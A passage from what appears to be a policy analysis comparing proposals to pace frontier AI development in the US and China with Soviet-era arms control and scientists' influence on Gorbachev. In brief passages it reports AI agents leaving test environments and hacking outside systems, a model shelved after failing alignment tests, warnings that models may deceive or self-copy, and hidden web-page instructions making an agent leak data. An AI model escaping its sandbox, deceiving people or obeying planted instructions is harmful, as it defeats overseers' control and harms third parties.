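| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The delays are short because staff continue their research during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Suppose they work twice as fast with the old model as they would without AI, and would work 2.5 times as fast with the new one. In 60 days they make as much progress as they would in 120 days without AI, instead of 150. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days. The 60-day wait therefore sets them back 12 days, but these delays add up because each late model also makes its successors later.

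The two-month figure assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland called generous. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by then. Amodei's version would also cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Lifland stresses that both his estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. The underlying model also assumes that better AI greatly speeds up research. If AI helps researchers less than that, using older models is less of a handicap and each wait slows progress less.

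Capping computing power has a larger effect because it immediately takes resources away from research, whichever model the researchers use. Larsen and Dean would have companies log their chip use and let an independent auditor check the totals. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a co-author, posting as elifland and romeo, judged such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period does more later.

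These numbers matter for the claim of one-sided constraint because they show how much of its lead the United States would give up. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Gould and Bostock are right, his 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so its rivals can still use their new models immediately.

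Lifland wants far more restraint than Amodei and accepts that it would have to be mutual. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume it as slowly as possible if China seemed determined to keep racing.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the US would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from American ones by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones, and they could also steal models and algorithms. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The US would still lose ground, but less than if China kept its pace, and the effect would be smaller the more Chinese companies relied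 on their own research.

### Legislatures and voters

State legislatures have done more than Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency legislation. They are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Such rules add some paperwork and reduce companies' privacy somewhat, and they might embarrass a careless company into slowing down, but they do not limit how fast anyone trains a model.

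In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state AI laws urged the frontier companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They had already regulated the companies and were now asking them to restrain themselves voluntarily as well.

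The proposals in Congress are much stronger, but none has passed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A separate bill for a moratorium on building data centres has not become law either. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's more modest proposals met a chilly reception outside his own company. In June he had asked for something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and the power to keep unsafe models off the market.

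The November 2026 midterm elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026). Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that improves itself is a priority for the new Congress. But voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, much as West Germans in 1983 had other reasons to choose Kohl, and Trump can veto what the new majority passes. Investors worried less about safety laws than about data centres. Reuters reported in November that they feared the Democratic victory would slow construction.

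The European Union has gone further than the United States in passing binding AI law. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

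The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so the campaign of 2026 cannot be responsible for all of it. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese companies, which does not fit the claim that restraint binds only democracies. However, it does not apply to Chinese companies' business at home, and it affects American companies more because they have more European customers.

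### Data centres

Local opposition to data centers has a much larger measurable effect. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, by Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, and found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. The total for 2025 alone was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

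Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, across 49 states. An Ipsos survey in late 2025 also found that nearly half of Americans did not want a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*.

That headline's claim that opponents "successfully blocked" all $130 billion is too strong, because the tracker's total includes delayed projects. In the tracker's earlier count, blocked projects made up less than 30 percent of the total value. If that share held in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion and delayed the rest. Developers may still finish delayed projects, and those who lose a site in one county can look for another. The totals also cover the announced cost of projects that take years to build, so they can't simply be subtracted from one year's investment.

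Even so, losing computing power probably slows AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, has grown at a steady rate, and so has computing power. On those assumptions, halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth of time horizons. The result fails if AI can keep improving itself through better software without more chips, and Amodei and the AI Futures Project both worry about something close to that.

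Opposition to data centres is therefore stronger evidence for the first half of the one-sided constraint claim than anything safety advocates have done. Foreign governments may have encouraged this opposition, but little of it seems to come from safety advocacy. Data Center Watch found that opponents' motives were mostly local, and Amodei sees their hostility largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

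### Limits that the government or the companies imposed for other reasons

Citing national security, the US government has restricted frontier models more sharply than any safety campaign has. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Nolan reports that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency.

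Critics who say safety advocates hold America back should not blame them for these weeks of suspension, because an administration that wanted to beat China imposed it. Warnings about dangerous models may have made officials readier to act, but the legal basis was export control. Suspending a finished model also costs its maker revenue but doesn't necessarily stop work on the next one.

OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay for customers was probably a matter of weeks. The news came two weeks after Amodei's essay, when the companies were under unusual scrutiny,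 and pressure from staff and the public may have made OpenAI stricter. But a company that sells to businesses has good commercial reasons not to release a deceptive model, and the Hugging Face attack was a recent example of what could go wrong. OpenAI had already deactivated the unreleased model involved in that attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

OpenAI's record also includes pressure that failed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The same day, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the postponement did not mean it was short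 of money for research.

### Regulatory capture and hype

Many critics doubt that AI companies' calls for restraint are meant to restrain the companies themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Anthropic was leading the AI race, and Amodei wanted the government to require all AI companies to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already did. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

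Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators are unlikely to stay independent. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on the same funders as Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

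Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection. He now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test the models. Lifland, who thinks the essay far too weak overall, supports all these requirements. But a legal mandate would not determine who pays the evaluators, and the essay's critics can fairly say that Anthropic would still find the rules easier to meet than a newcomer would.

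The hype charge is that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employees' statement, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. He suspected that people look for ulterior motives partly because the alternative is frightening. Sincerity is weak evidence about the danger, and O'Callahan could vouch only for the signatories he knew. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because we don't have to take OpenAI's word that it happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

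Both charges can be partly right even if the danger is real. They also weaken the complaint that safety advocates are handing China the lead. If Karpf is right, the rules Anthropic wants would burden it little, and China would gain correspondingly little from a slowdown made up of such rules.

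## How peace activism affected Soviet and Warsaw Pact decisions

Independent protest in the Soviet bloc was tiny by Western standards, and there is little sign that it changed any weapons decision. A few Soviet scientists who worked with American colleagues and could speak directly to the leadership had much more influence. Historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet economy was also failing and Mikhail Gorbachev was an unusual leader.

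### Protest inside the bloc

The largest independent peace movement in the Warsaw Pact appeared in East Germany in late 1981. In a confidential report of May 1982, Robert Farlow, an analyst at the US State Department, called it the only grassroots peace protest in Eastern Europe. The report is now in the Reagan Library folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). A sympathetic East German estimate put the number of activists at 2,000 to 5,000. Most were young people or intellectuals, and they could follow the West German protests on television. The Lutheran Church, the only major institution the state did not control, sheltered them. Unlike the official peace organisations, they criticised the weapons of both sides.

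The East German government tolerated the movement at first. Its leader, Erich Honecker, had been praising the West German protests, and his party seems to have expected some protest at home to make its campaign against NATO more convincing abroad. Activists took advantage of this, and in early 1982 a Lutheran pastor, Rainer Eppelmann, wrote the Berlin Appeal, which called for "occupation troops" to leave both German states and for East German society to be much less militarised. It had 35 signatures at first. The authorities arrested Eppelmann after the appeal appeared in West Germany, but soon released him when the church intervened.

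Many activists wore a badge with the motto "Swords into Ploughshares". Its design came from a Soviet peace memorial at the United Nations in New York, which made it awkward for a communist government to ban. On 13 February 1982, the anniversary of the Allied bombing of Dresden, 1,500 young people marched to the city's ruined Frauenkirche, lit candles and sang hymns. Farlow called this the first unauthorised peace demonstration in East German history. The Bonn march of the previous October was more than 150 times as large.

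The government then changed course. On 22 March Klaus Gysi, the state secretary for church affairs, told church leaders that the state would treat the badge as proof of membership in an illegal association. Anyone who kept wearing it risked expulsion from school or an apprenticeship. The church expressed dismay but said it could not protect people who disobeyed. Gysi admitted to the American ambassador that party leaders feared a political opposition like Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement. Activists had planned more marches for that spring, but none took place.

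The protests had at most one small effect on military policy. In March 1982 the East German parliament made women liable to conscription in wartime and lengthened reservists' training from 21 to 24 months. Rumours had also predicted that ordinary conscripts' service would rise from 18 to 24 months. It did not, and Farlow speculated that the government might have held back to avoid giving the movement a new grievance. East German leaders could not have withdrawn the SS-20s even if the protesters had won them over, because the missiles belonged to the Soviet Union.

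The Trust Group, an independent group of eleven people in Moscow, wanted more contact between Soviet and American citizens. There is no sign that it affected a weapons decision. More Soviet citizens may have agreed with the group than joined it, since members risked prison, but so small a group could not put much pressure on the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

### Scientists with access to the leadership

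After Reagan proposed a missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, Yevgeny Velikhov organised a Committee of Soviet Scientists. Velikhov was a physicist, an expert on high-powered lasers and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American physicists had given up their old opposition to missile defences. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), the federation's chairman, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, recounts that they had not, and that he and some colleagues went to Moscow that November.

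The Americans did not know then that Velikhov was advising Gorbachev, a rising member of the leadership. Velikhov accompanied him to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took power.

Doctors had a similar connection. Yevgeny Chazov, a cardiologist who treated Soviet leaders, and the American cardiologist Bernard Lown founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won a Nobel Peace Prize. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews to trace the influence of such transnational networks from the 1950s to the 1990s. He concludes that they were sometimes crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The physicists' influence is easier to trace through individual decisions.

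### The test moratorium and the American seismometers

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused, but Gorbachev kept extending the moratorium, eventually to February 1987. The Soviet Union went about eighteen months without testing while the United States continued, which is the opposite of what we would expect if advocacy constrained democracies more than their authoritarian rivals.

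American officials replied that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still needed tests for the MX and Trident II missiles. If they were right, Moscow gave up little by pausing. They also argued that nobody could verify a test ban.

Doubts about verification had long prevented a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground explosions. American opponents of a full ban claimed that Soviet engineers could make a test's seismic signal 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. The Soviet government distrusted the many on-site inspections that the United States wanted.

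Seismologists could answer part of this. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a half-kiloton explosion 4,000 kilometres away in Kazakhstan at the same time as a strong earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake hid the explosion at frequencies of 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the earthquake's signal was much weaker at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, so the explosion stood out there. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this record in July 1986.

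In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov recalls that he began looking at the international seismic network because verification seemed to be the main obstacle to a nuclear test ban. In October 1985 he suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation might monitor the Soviet halt in testing, since the American government was not interested.

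*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, an account by three participants (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), describes a workshop that Velikhov and von Hippel held in Moscow in May 1986. There Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that the group and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around the main test sites of both countries. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and then signed an agreement. On 9 July American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, where they set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

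When Velikhov briefed the Politburo, many members disliked the idea of letting Americans in while the United States offered nothing in return. Gorbachev then asked him whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov replied that the Americans were "already here". Von Hippel heard this from Velikhov, so the account rests on one participant's memory. If it is accurate, the project's speed helped Velikhov and Gorbachev get past a reluctant Politburo, because the Americans had already arrived.

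The scientists may not have persuaded Gorbachev to stop testing in the first place. Nikita Khrushchev had used the same tactic in 1958, when he stopped tests unilaterally and President Dwight Eisenhower joined him five months later. The scientists' clearest contribution was the foreign monitoring, which greatly weakened the American argument about verification. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The measure did not become law, and Congress did not force a halt to American testing until 1992.

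### The advice against copying SDI

Reagan's plan gave Soviet weapons designers a reason to ask for a missile defence system of their own. In the late 1960s one institute had already suggested shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams, and in the early 1980s a senior figure in the missile industry had proposed putting interceptors in orbit.

Velikhov led a critical review of the Soviet laser proposals in 1983. The next year Roald Sagdeev, director of the Space Research Institute, and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin led a study that urged an "asymmetric response", arguing that building countermeasures against an American system would be much cheaper than copying it. The American physicist Richard Garwin had helped the Soviet scientists understand that SDI's huge orbiting laser stations would be vulnerable to attack and that a defender would struggle to tell real warheads from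 lightweight decoys in space.

Gorbachev dismissed missile defence as "sheer fantasy" in a September 1985 interview with Time. Von Hippel writes that over the next two years the Soviet Union phased out most of the missile defence programmes Gorbachev had inherited.

It is harder to say how much the scientists caused this. Podvig (2013), who has studied the Soviet documents, finds no single Soviet view of SDI and describes policy as the result of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and the political leadership. According to *How We Ended the Cold War*, an article in The Nation, Soviet leaders thought the United States was unlikely ever to deploy such a system, and would have answered one with more missiles or cheap technology for defeating it. On that view, the scientists recommended what Moscow would probably have done anyway, though they still gave Gorbachev technical arguments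 to use against designers who wanted funding.

Gorbachev still worried about SDI after deciding not to copy it. Until 1987 his government refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a later study of official Soviet documents, concludes that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control.

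Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, urged Gorbachev to give up this condition. The authorities released him in December 1986 after nearly seven years of exile in Gorky, and he then argued publicly that SDI would collapse under its own weight. Some scientists with access to the leadership disagreed with him. In Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov describes a forum where Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev a memo that also recommended separating SDI from disarmament, and Gorbachev soon did so. Yakovlev's private memo probably mattered more than Sakharov's speeches, which Sakharov could not have given a few months earlier.

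Even Velikhov could not always persuade the Soviet government. In 1987 he arranged for American congressmen and journalists to inspect a radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington considered a violation of the 1972 treaty, and the government later agreed to dismantle it. But when he asked to open a laser site at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had portrayed as part of a secret Soviet counterpart to SDI, officials refused for two years. American visitors finally saw the lasers in 1989 and found them very weak, and a US weapons expert who saw the photographs called them toys.

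### The paradox of state strength

Evangelista used nuclear testing and missile defence to develop a general theory about closed states. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) rests on the following reasoning:

1. In a highly centralised state, most outsiders get nowhere, because only the few people at the top matter.
2. An adviser whom the leader trusts can bring in ideas and evidence from abroad, as Velikhov did.
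3. If the adviser persuades the leader, few people can block the new policy.
4. When the system opens up, campaigners can promote their ideas much more freely, but they find it harder to get anyone to carry them out.

He found that after 1989, foreign and domestic supporters of disarmament in Moscow faced fewer restrictions than before but had less effect on policy.

The theory fits the case of the seismic stations well. Campaigners in Washington had easy access to the House of Representatives but could not get the government as a whole to adopt a test ban, while one well-placed physicist in Moscow got American instruments to a nuclear test site within weeks.

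The later decline in influence has other possible explanations. The Soviet state was falling apart and running out of money after 1989, so any group would have found it harder to get policies carried out. Private contacts could still produce large results. At a workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to the deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the resulting deal disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, between 1993 and 2013. This is only a partial exception to Evangelista's theory, because Neff had reached an official who would soon become Russia's minister of atomic energy, and the sales brought in roughly $17 billion.

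### One idea in three countries

Thomas Risse, then publishing as Risse-Kappen, compared the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States in a 1994 article reprinted in his *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. He traced the idea of common security, which held that in the nuclear age neither side could be safe unless the other felt safe too. West German Social Democrats, above all Egon Bahr, promoted the idea, and Bahr took it to an international commission led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the commission who ran the Moscow institute that studied the United States, later advised Gorbachev.

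The commission published its report in 1982. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the superpowers "can only be mutual". He later described his views as close or identical to those of European Social Democrats, including Bahr. Risse concedes that Gorbachev might have said this to make his views look respectable, but argues that the similar wording and the many personal contacts make real influence likely.

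| Country | How a new idea could enter politics | What happened to common security |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Few ways in; its supporters had to reach the top leaders | Gorbachev adopted it less than four years after the Palme report |
| West Germany | Harder to enter than American politics, but parties, churches and unions then built a lasting consensus | Government and opposition both accepted it after about ten years |
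| United States | Many ways in, but supporters had to build a majority among competing groups | It never became a mainstream policy |

Risse explains the difference by arguing that each political system filters ideas in its own way. American arms-control advocates helped save the 1972 treaty because they had powerful allies in Congress, including Senator Sam Nunn. But when the House voted for a test moratorium in 1986, Nunn and other leading Democrats joined the administration and the Republicans to defeat it. The advocates had the same access both times, but they could win only when enough powerful people already agreed with them.

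Ideas also had to suit the people who received them. Common security appealed to West Germans, who were used to political compromise, while many Americans still saw the Soviet Union simply as an enemy. Risse suggests that Gorbachev liked the domestic programme of the European Social Democrats and may have trusted their foreign policy for that reason. With only three countries to compare, the effect of political institutions is difficult to separate from that of existing opinions.

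The same contacts carried detailed military proposals. *Confidence Building Defense*, a retrospective on the West German researcher Lutz Unterseher, traces how his ideas about purely defensive armies reached Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers. It cautiously concludes that these ideas likely helped shape the unilateral cut of half a million troops that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. By then, Gorbachev also had strong financial reasons to make the cut.

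### Economic strain

The economic explanation is that Soviet leaders made concessions because they could no longer afford the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the new ideas were largely a product of economic decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s defence took about 40 percent of the state budget and 15 to 20 percent of national output, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising too. In October 1986 Gorbachev warned the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

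Gorbachev at first increased military spending. His predecessors had capped its growth, but he wrote an increase into the 1986–1990 plan. He also escalated the war in Afghanistan. He apparently expected faster economic growth to pay for these policies. By 1988 it was clear that this growth would not come, and the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 8.8 percent. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that his foreign policy became truly radical only then. After the troop cut, the Politburo considered publishing the real cost of defence, but Gorbachev objected that people would then think the cuts absurdly small.

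They add that Gorbachev's conservative rivals and many in the military also wanted to spend less on the Soviet Union's commitments abroad. If so, almost any leader would eventually have moved in the same direction, with or without advice from foreign scientists.

Risse replies that poverty does not determine which policy a government chooses. China reformed its economy under roughly similar conditions while keeping its repressive political system. Gorbachev's two immediate predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced a similar economy but left the missile talks in 1983 and sped up deployment of new nuclear weapons. Risse also disputes the claim that Reagan's arms build-up forced the change, because Soviet conservatives took the build-up as a reason to arm further.

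The economic explanation accounts for the troop cuts of 1988 much better than for the decisions of 1985 and 1986. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and admitted the American seismologists while he was still planning to spend more on weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that both moves cost little and made the Soviet Union look good, and they do think he was trying in these years to improve his position in the Cold War without giving up traditional interests. But financial pressure did not require him to accept foreign monitors over the objections of many of his colleagues. For missile defence, economics and the scientists' advice both favoured the cheaper option, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more.

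In *The Gorbachev Revolution*, Jack Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev needed calmer relations with the West to modernise the economy, and that his main supporters, educated professionals, wanted them too. According to Snyder, their rivals in the arms industry and the party machine had used foreign threats to justify their own power. On this account, ideas such as common security were useful to Gorbachev at home, whoever had thought of them first.

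### How much depended on Gorbachev

Risse accepts that how much the foreign contacts influenced policy depended almost entirely on whether the leadership would listen. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), the interviewer Metta Spencer says Velikhov had been influential since Brezhnev's time. The Committee of Soviet Scientists was already meeting Americans under Andropov and Chernenko, but its greatest successes came after Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

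An earlier case, under Brezhnev, suggests that the leader did not have to be a reformer like Gorbachev. In the late 1960s American physicists persuaded senior Soviet physicists that simple countermeasures would defeat missile defences and that building them would speed up the arms race. Jeremy Stone, later the director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times to make the case. Von Hippel writes that these discussions helped lay the foundation for the 1972 treaty, in which Brezhnev's government accepted limits on its own missile defences as well as American ones. Physics Today's review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* also describes a growing understanding that missile defences might intensify the arms race, which eventually led to the treaty.

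Gorbachev's policies could also have been reversed. Snyder thought in 1988 that some of the new ideas were quite fragile, and that Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking member of the Politburo, might replace the programme with a more limited one if it ran into trouble. Western scientists could have done little about that, because their influence came through Gorbachev and his advisers.

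## What restrains AI development in China

China has no public campaign to slow AI, and its political system would not tolerate an American-style one. The people who press for caution are mostly senior scientists and policy scholars at state institutions. The government strictly controls what AI products may tell the public, but on catastrophic risks it has mainly issued advice. The shortage of advanced chips that Washington imposed has probably slowed Chinese companies more than any other limit.

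### Public opinion and public complaint

Chinese citizens who want a pause on frontier AI cannot vote for a party that promises one, because the Communist Party does not allow competitive national elections. They can sue an agency over a particular decision, but courts cannot strike down national policy. Campaign groups need official approval to register, and censors can delete posts and close accounts.

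Complaints about a specific harm sometimes work. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation of food-delivery riders whose apps set deadlines they could meet only by breaking traffic laws. The article spread widely, and the delivery platforms promised the riders more time. National rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. The leadership was already cracking down on the big internet companies, so the riders' complaint suited its plans. A demand to slow an industry the leadership wants to build up would not have that advantage.

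There is also little sign that most people in China want AI to slow down. In a 2024 poll of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", against 39 percent in the United States. Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer found a similar gap, with 72 percent of Chinese respondents trusting AI against 32 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people online in China, and warns that this sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Neither result measures support for a pause. People can like AI products and still fear what more powerful models might do, and people in a censored country hear fewer arguments for a pause.

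The state itself sometimes raises public alarm about AI. In March 2026, after a craze for OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can run on their own computers, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide nicknamed the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the software's mascot. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The warnings concerned data leaks and misinformation, not the loss of control over AI that worries American safety advocates.

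### Scientists and policy scholars

Several of China's best-known AI scientists share the American advocates' fears. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the dangers of AI. MIRI wants an international agreement to limit AI, so it had reason to select encouraging quotations, but these are public statements by people the state still employs.

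Yao, Zeng and Xue also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association has prominent leaders but is not a regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates its launch to February 2025, while the MIRI memo dates its founding to June. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main international body for AI safety.

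Chinese scientists have signed more specific demands when working with foreigners. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, they and Western colleagues issued a statement at Ditchley in England calling for coordinated global action. A second statement, from Beijing, proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Zeng also worked with foreign experts on a report for the World Internet Conference, an annual meeting that the Chinese government organises. Soviet physicists worked with Americans in roughly the same way in the 1980s, but nobody outside the leadership knows whether any Chinese scientist has the access that Yevgeny Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

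The scientists can reach officials. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI. Xi called there for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, words he repeated at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It is less clear how far the scientists have changed officials' minds. The Geopolitechs article judged that academic debate had only limited influence on policy. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, thought AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. He attributed this mainly to the technology itself, but also to groups within China that had raised the issue and gained some traction with leaders. He thought officials had not yet decided what to make of it.

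As China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out, the Party treats AI as a source of national strength, which seriously constrains what companies and scientists can do. A Chinese researcher can warn that AI might kill everyone, but publicly accusing the leadership of causing the danger would be far riskier. By contrast, American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could quit and tell reporters why.

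### Binding rules and official advice

China regulates AI products more heavily than the United States does, but the rules with legal force mostly concern content and consumer protection.

| Restraint | What it requires | Who enforces it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Public services that could sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms; output must uphold "core socialist values" | The Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies | Political content, also privacy and discrimination |
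| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden marks in the file data | The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies | Deception and rumours |
| Rules on AI companions (2026) | No virtual partners for minors | The Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | Harm to children and emotional dependence |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Companies assess their own systems, outside bodies check them, and regulators carry out spot checks | Nobody, because it is advice | Everything from false answers to loss of human control |
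| Companies' safety commitments | Testing for severe risks and plans to limit them | Nobody but the companies | Frontier risks |

The political rules are strict. A 2024 standard for generative AI services calls for companies to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. The first risk on the standard's list is content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the state. The standard only advises companies to be careful about long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves.

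The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one document can use it to cover chemical weapons, faulty software and criticism of the Party. HRIC (2026), a report by the New York group Human Rights in China, cites research finding that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. Counting every Chinese "AI safety" rule as a restraint on dangerous AI would therefore badly overstate the restraint. The political rules add cost and delay to a launch, but a company can satisfy them with filters and extra training on acceptable answers and still go on to build a more capable model.

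The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally to speed up its research without undergoing the security assessment. Amodei and the AI Futures Project worry most about this use.

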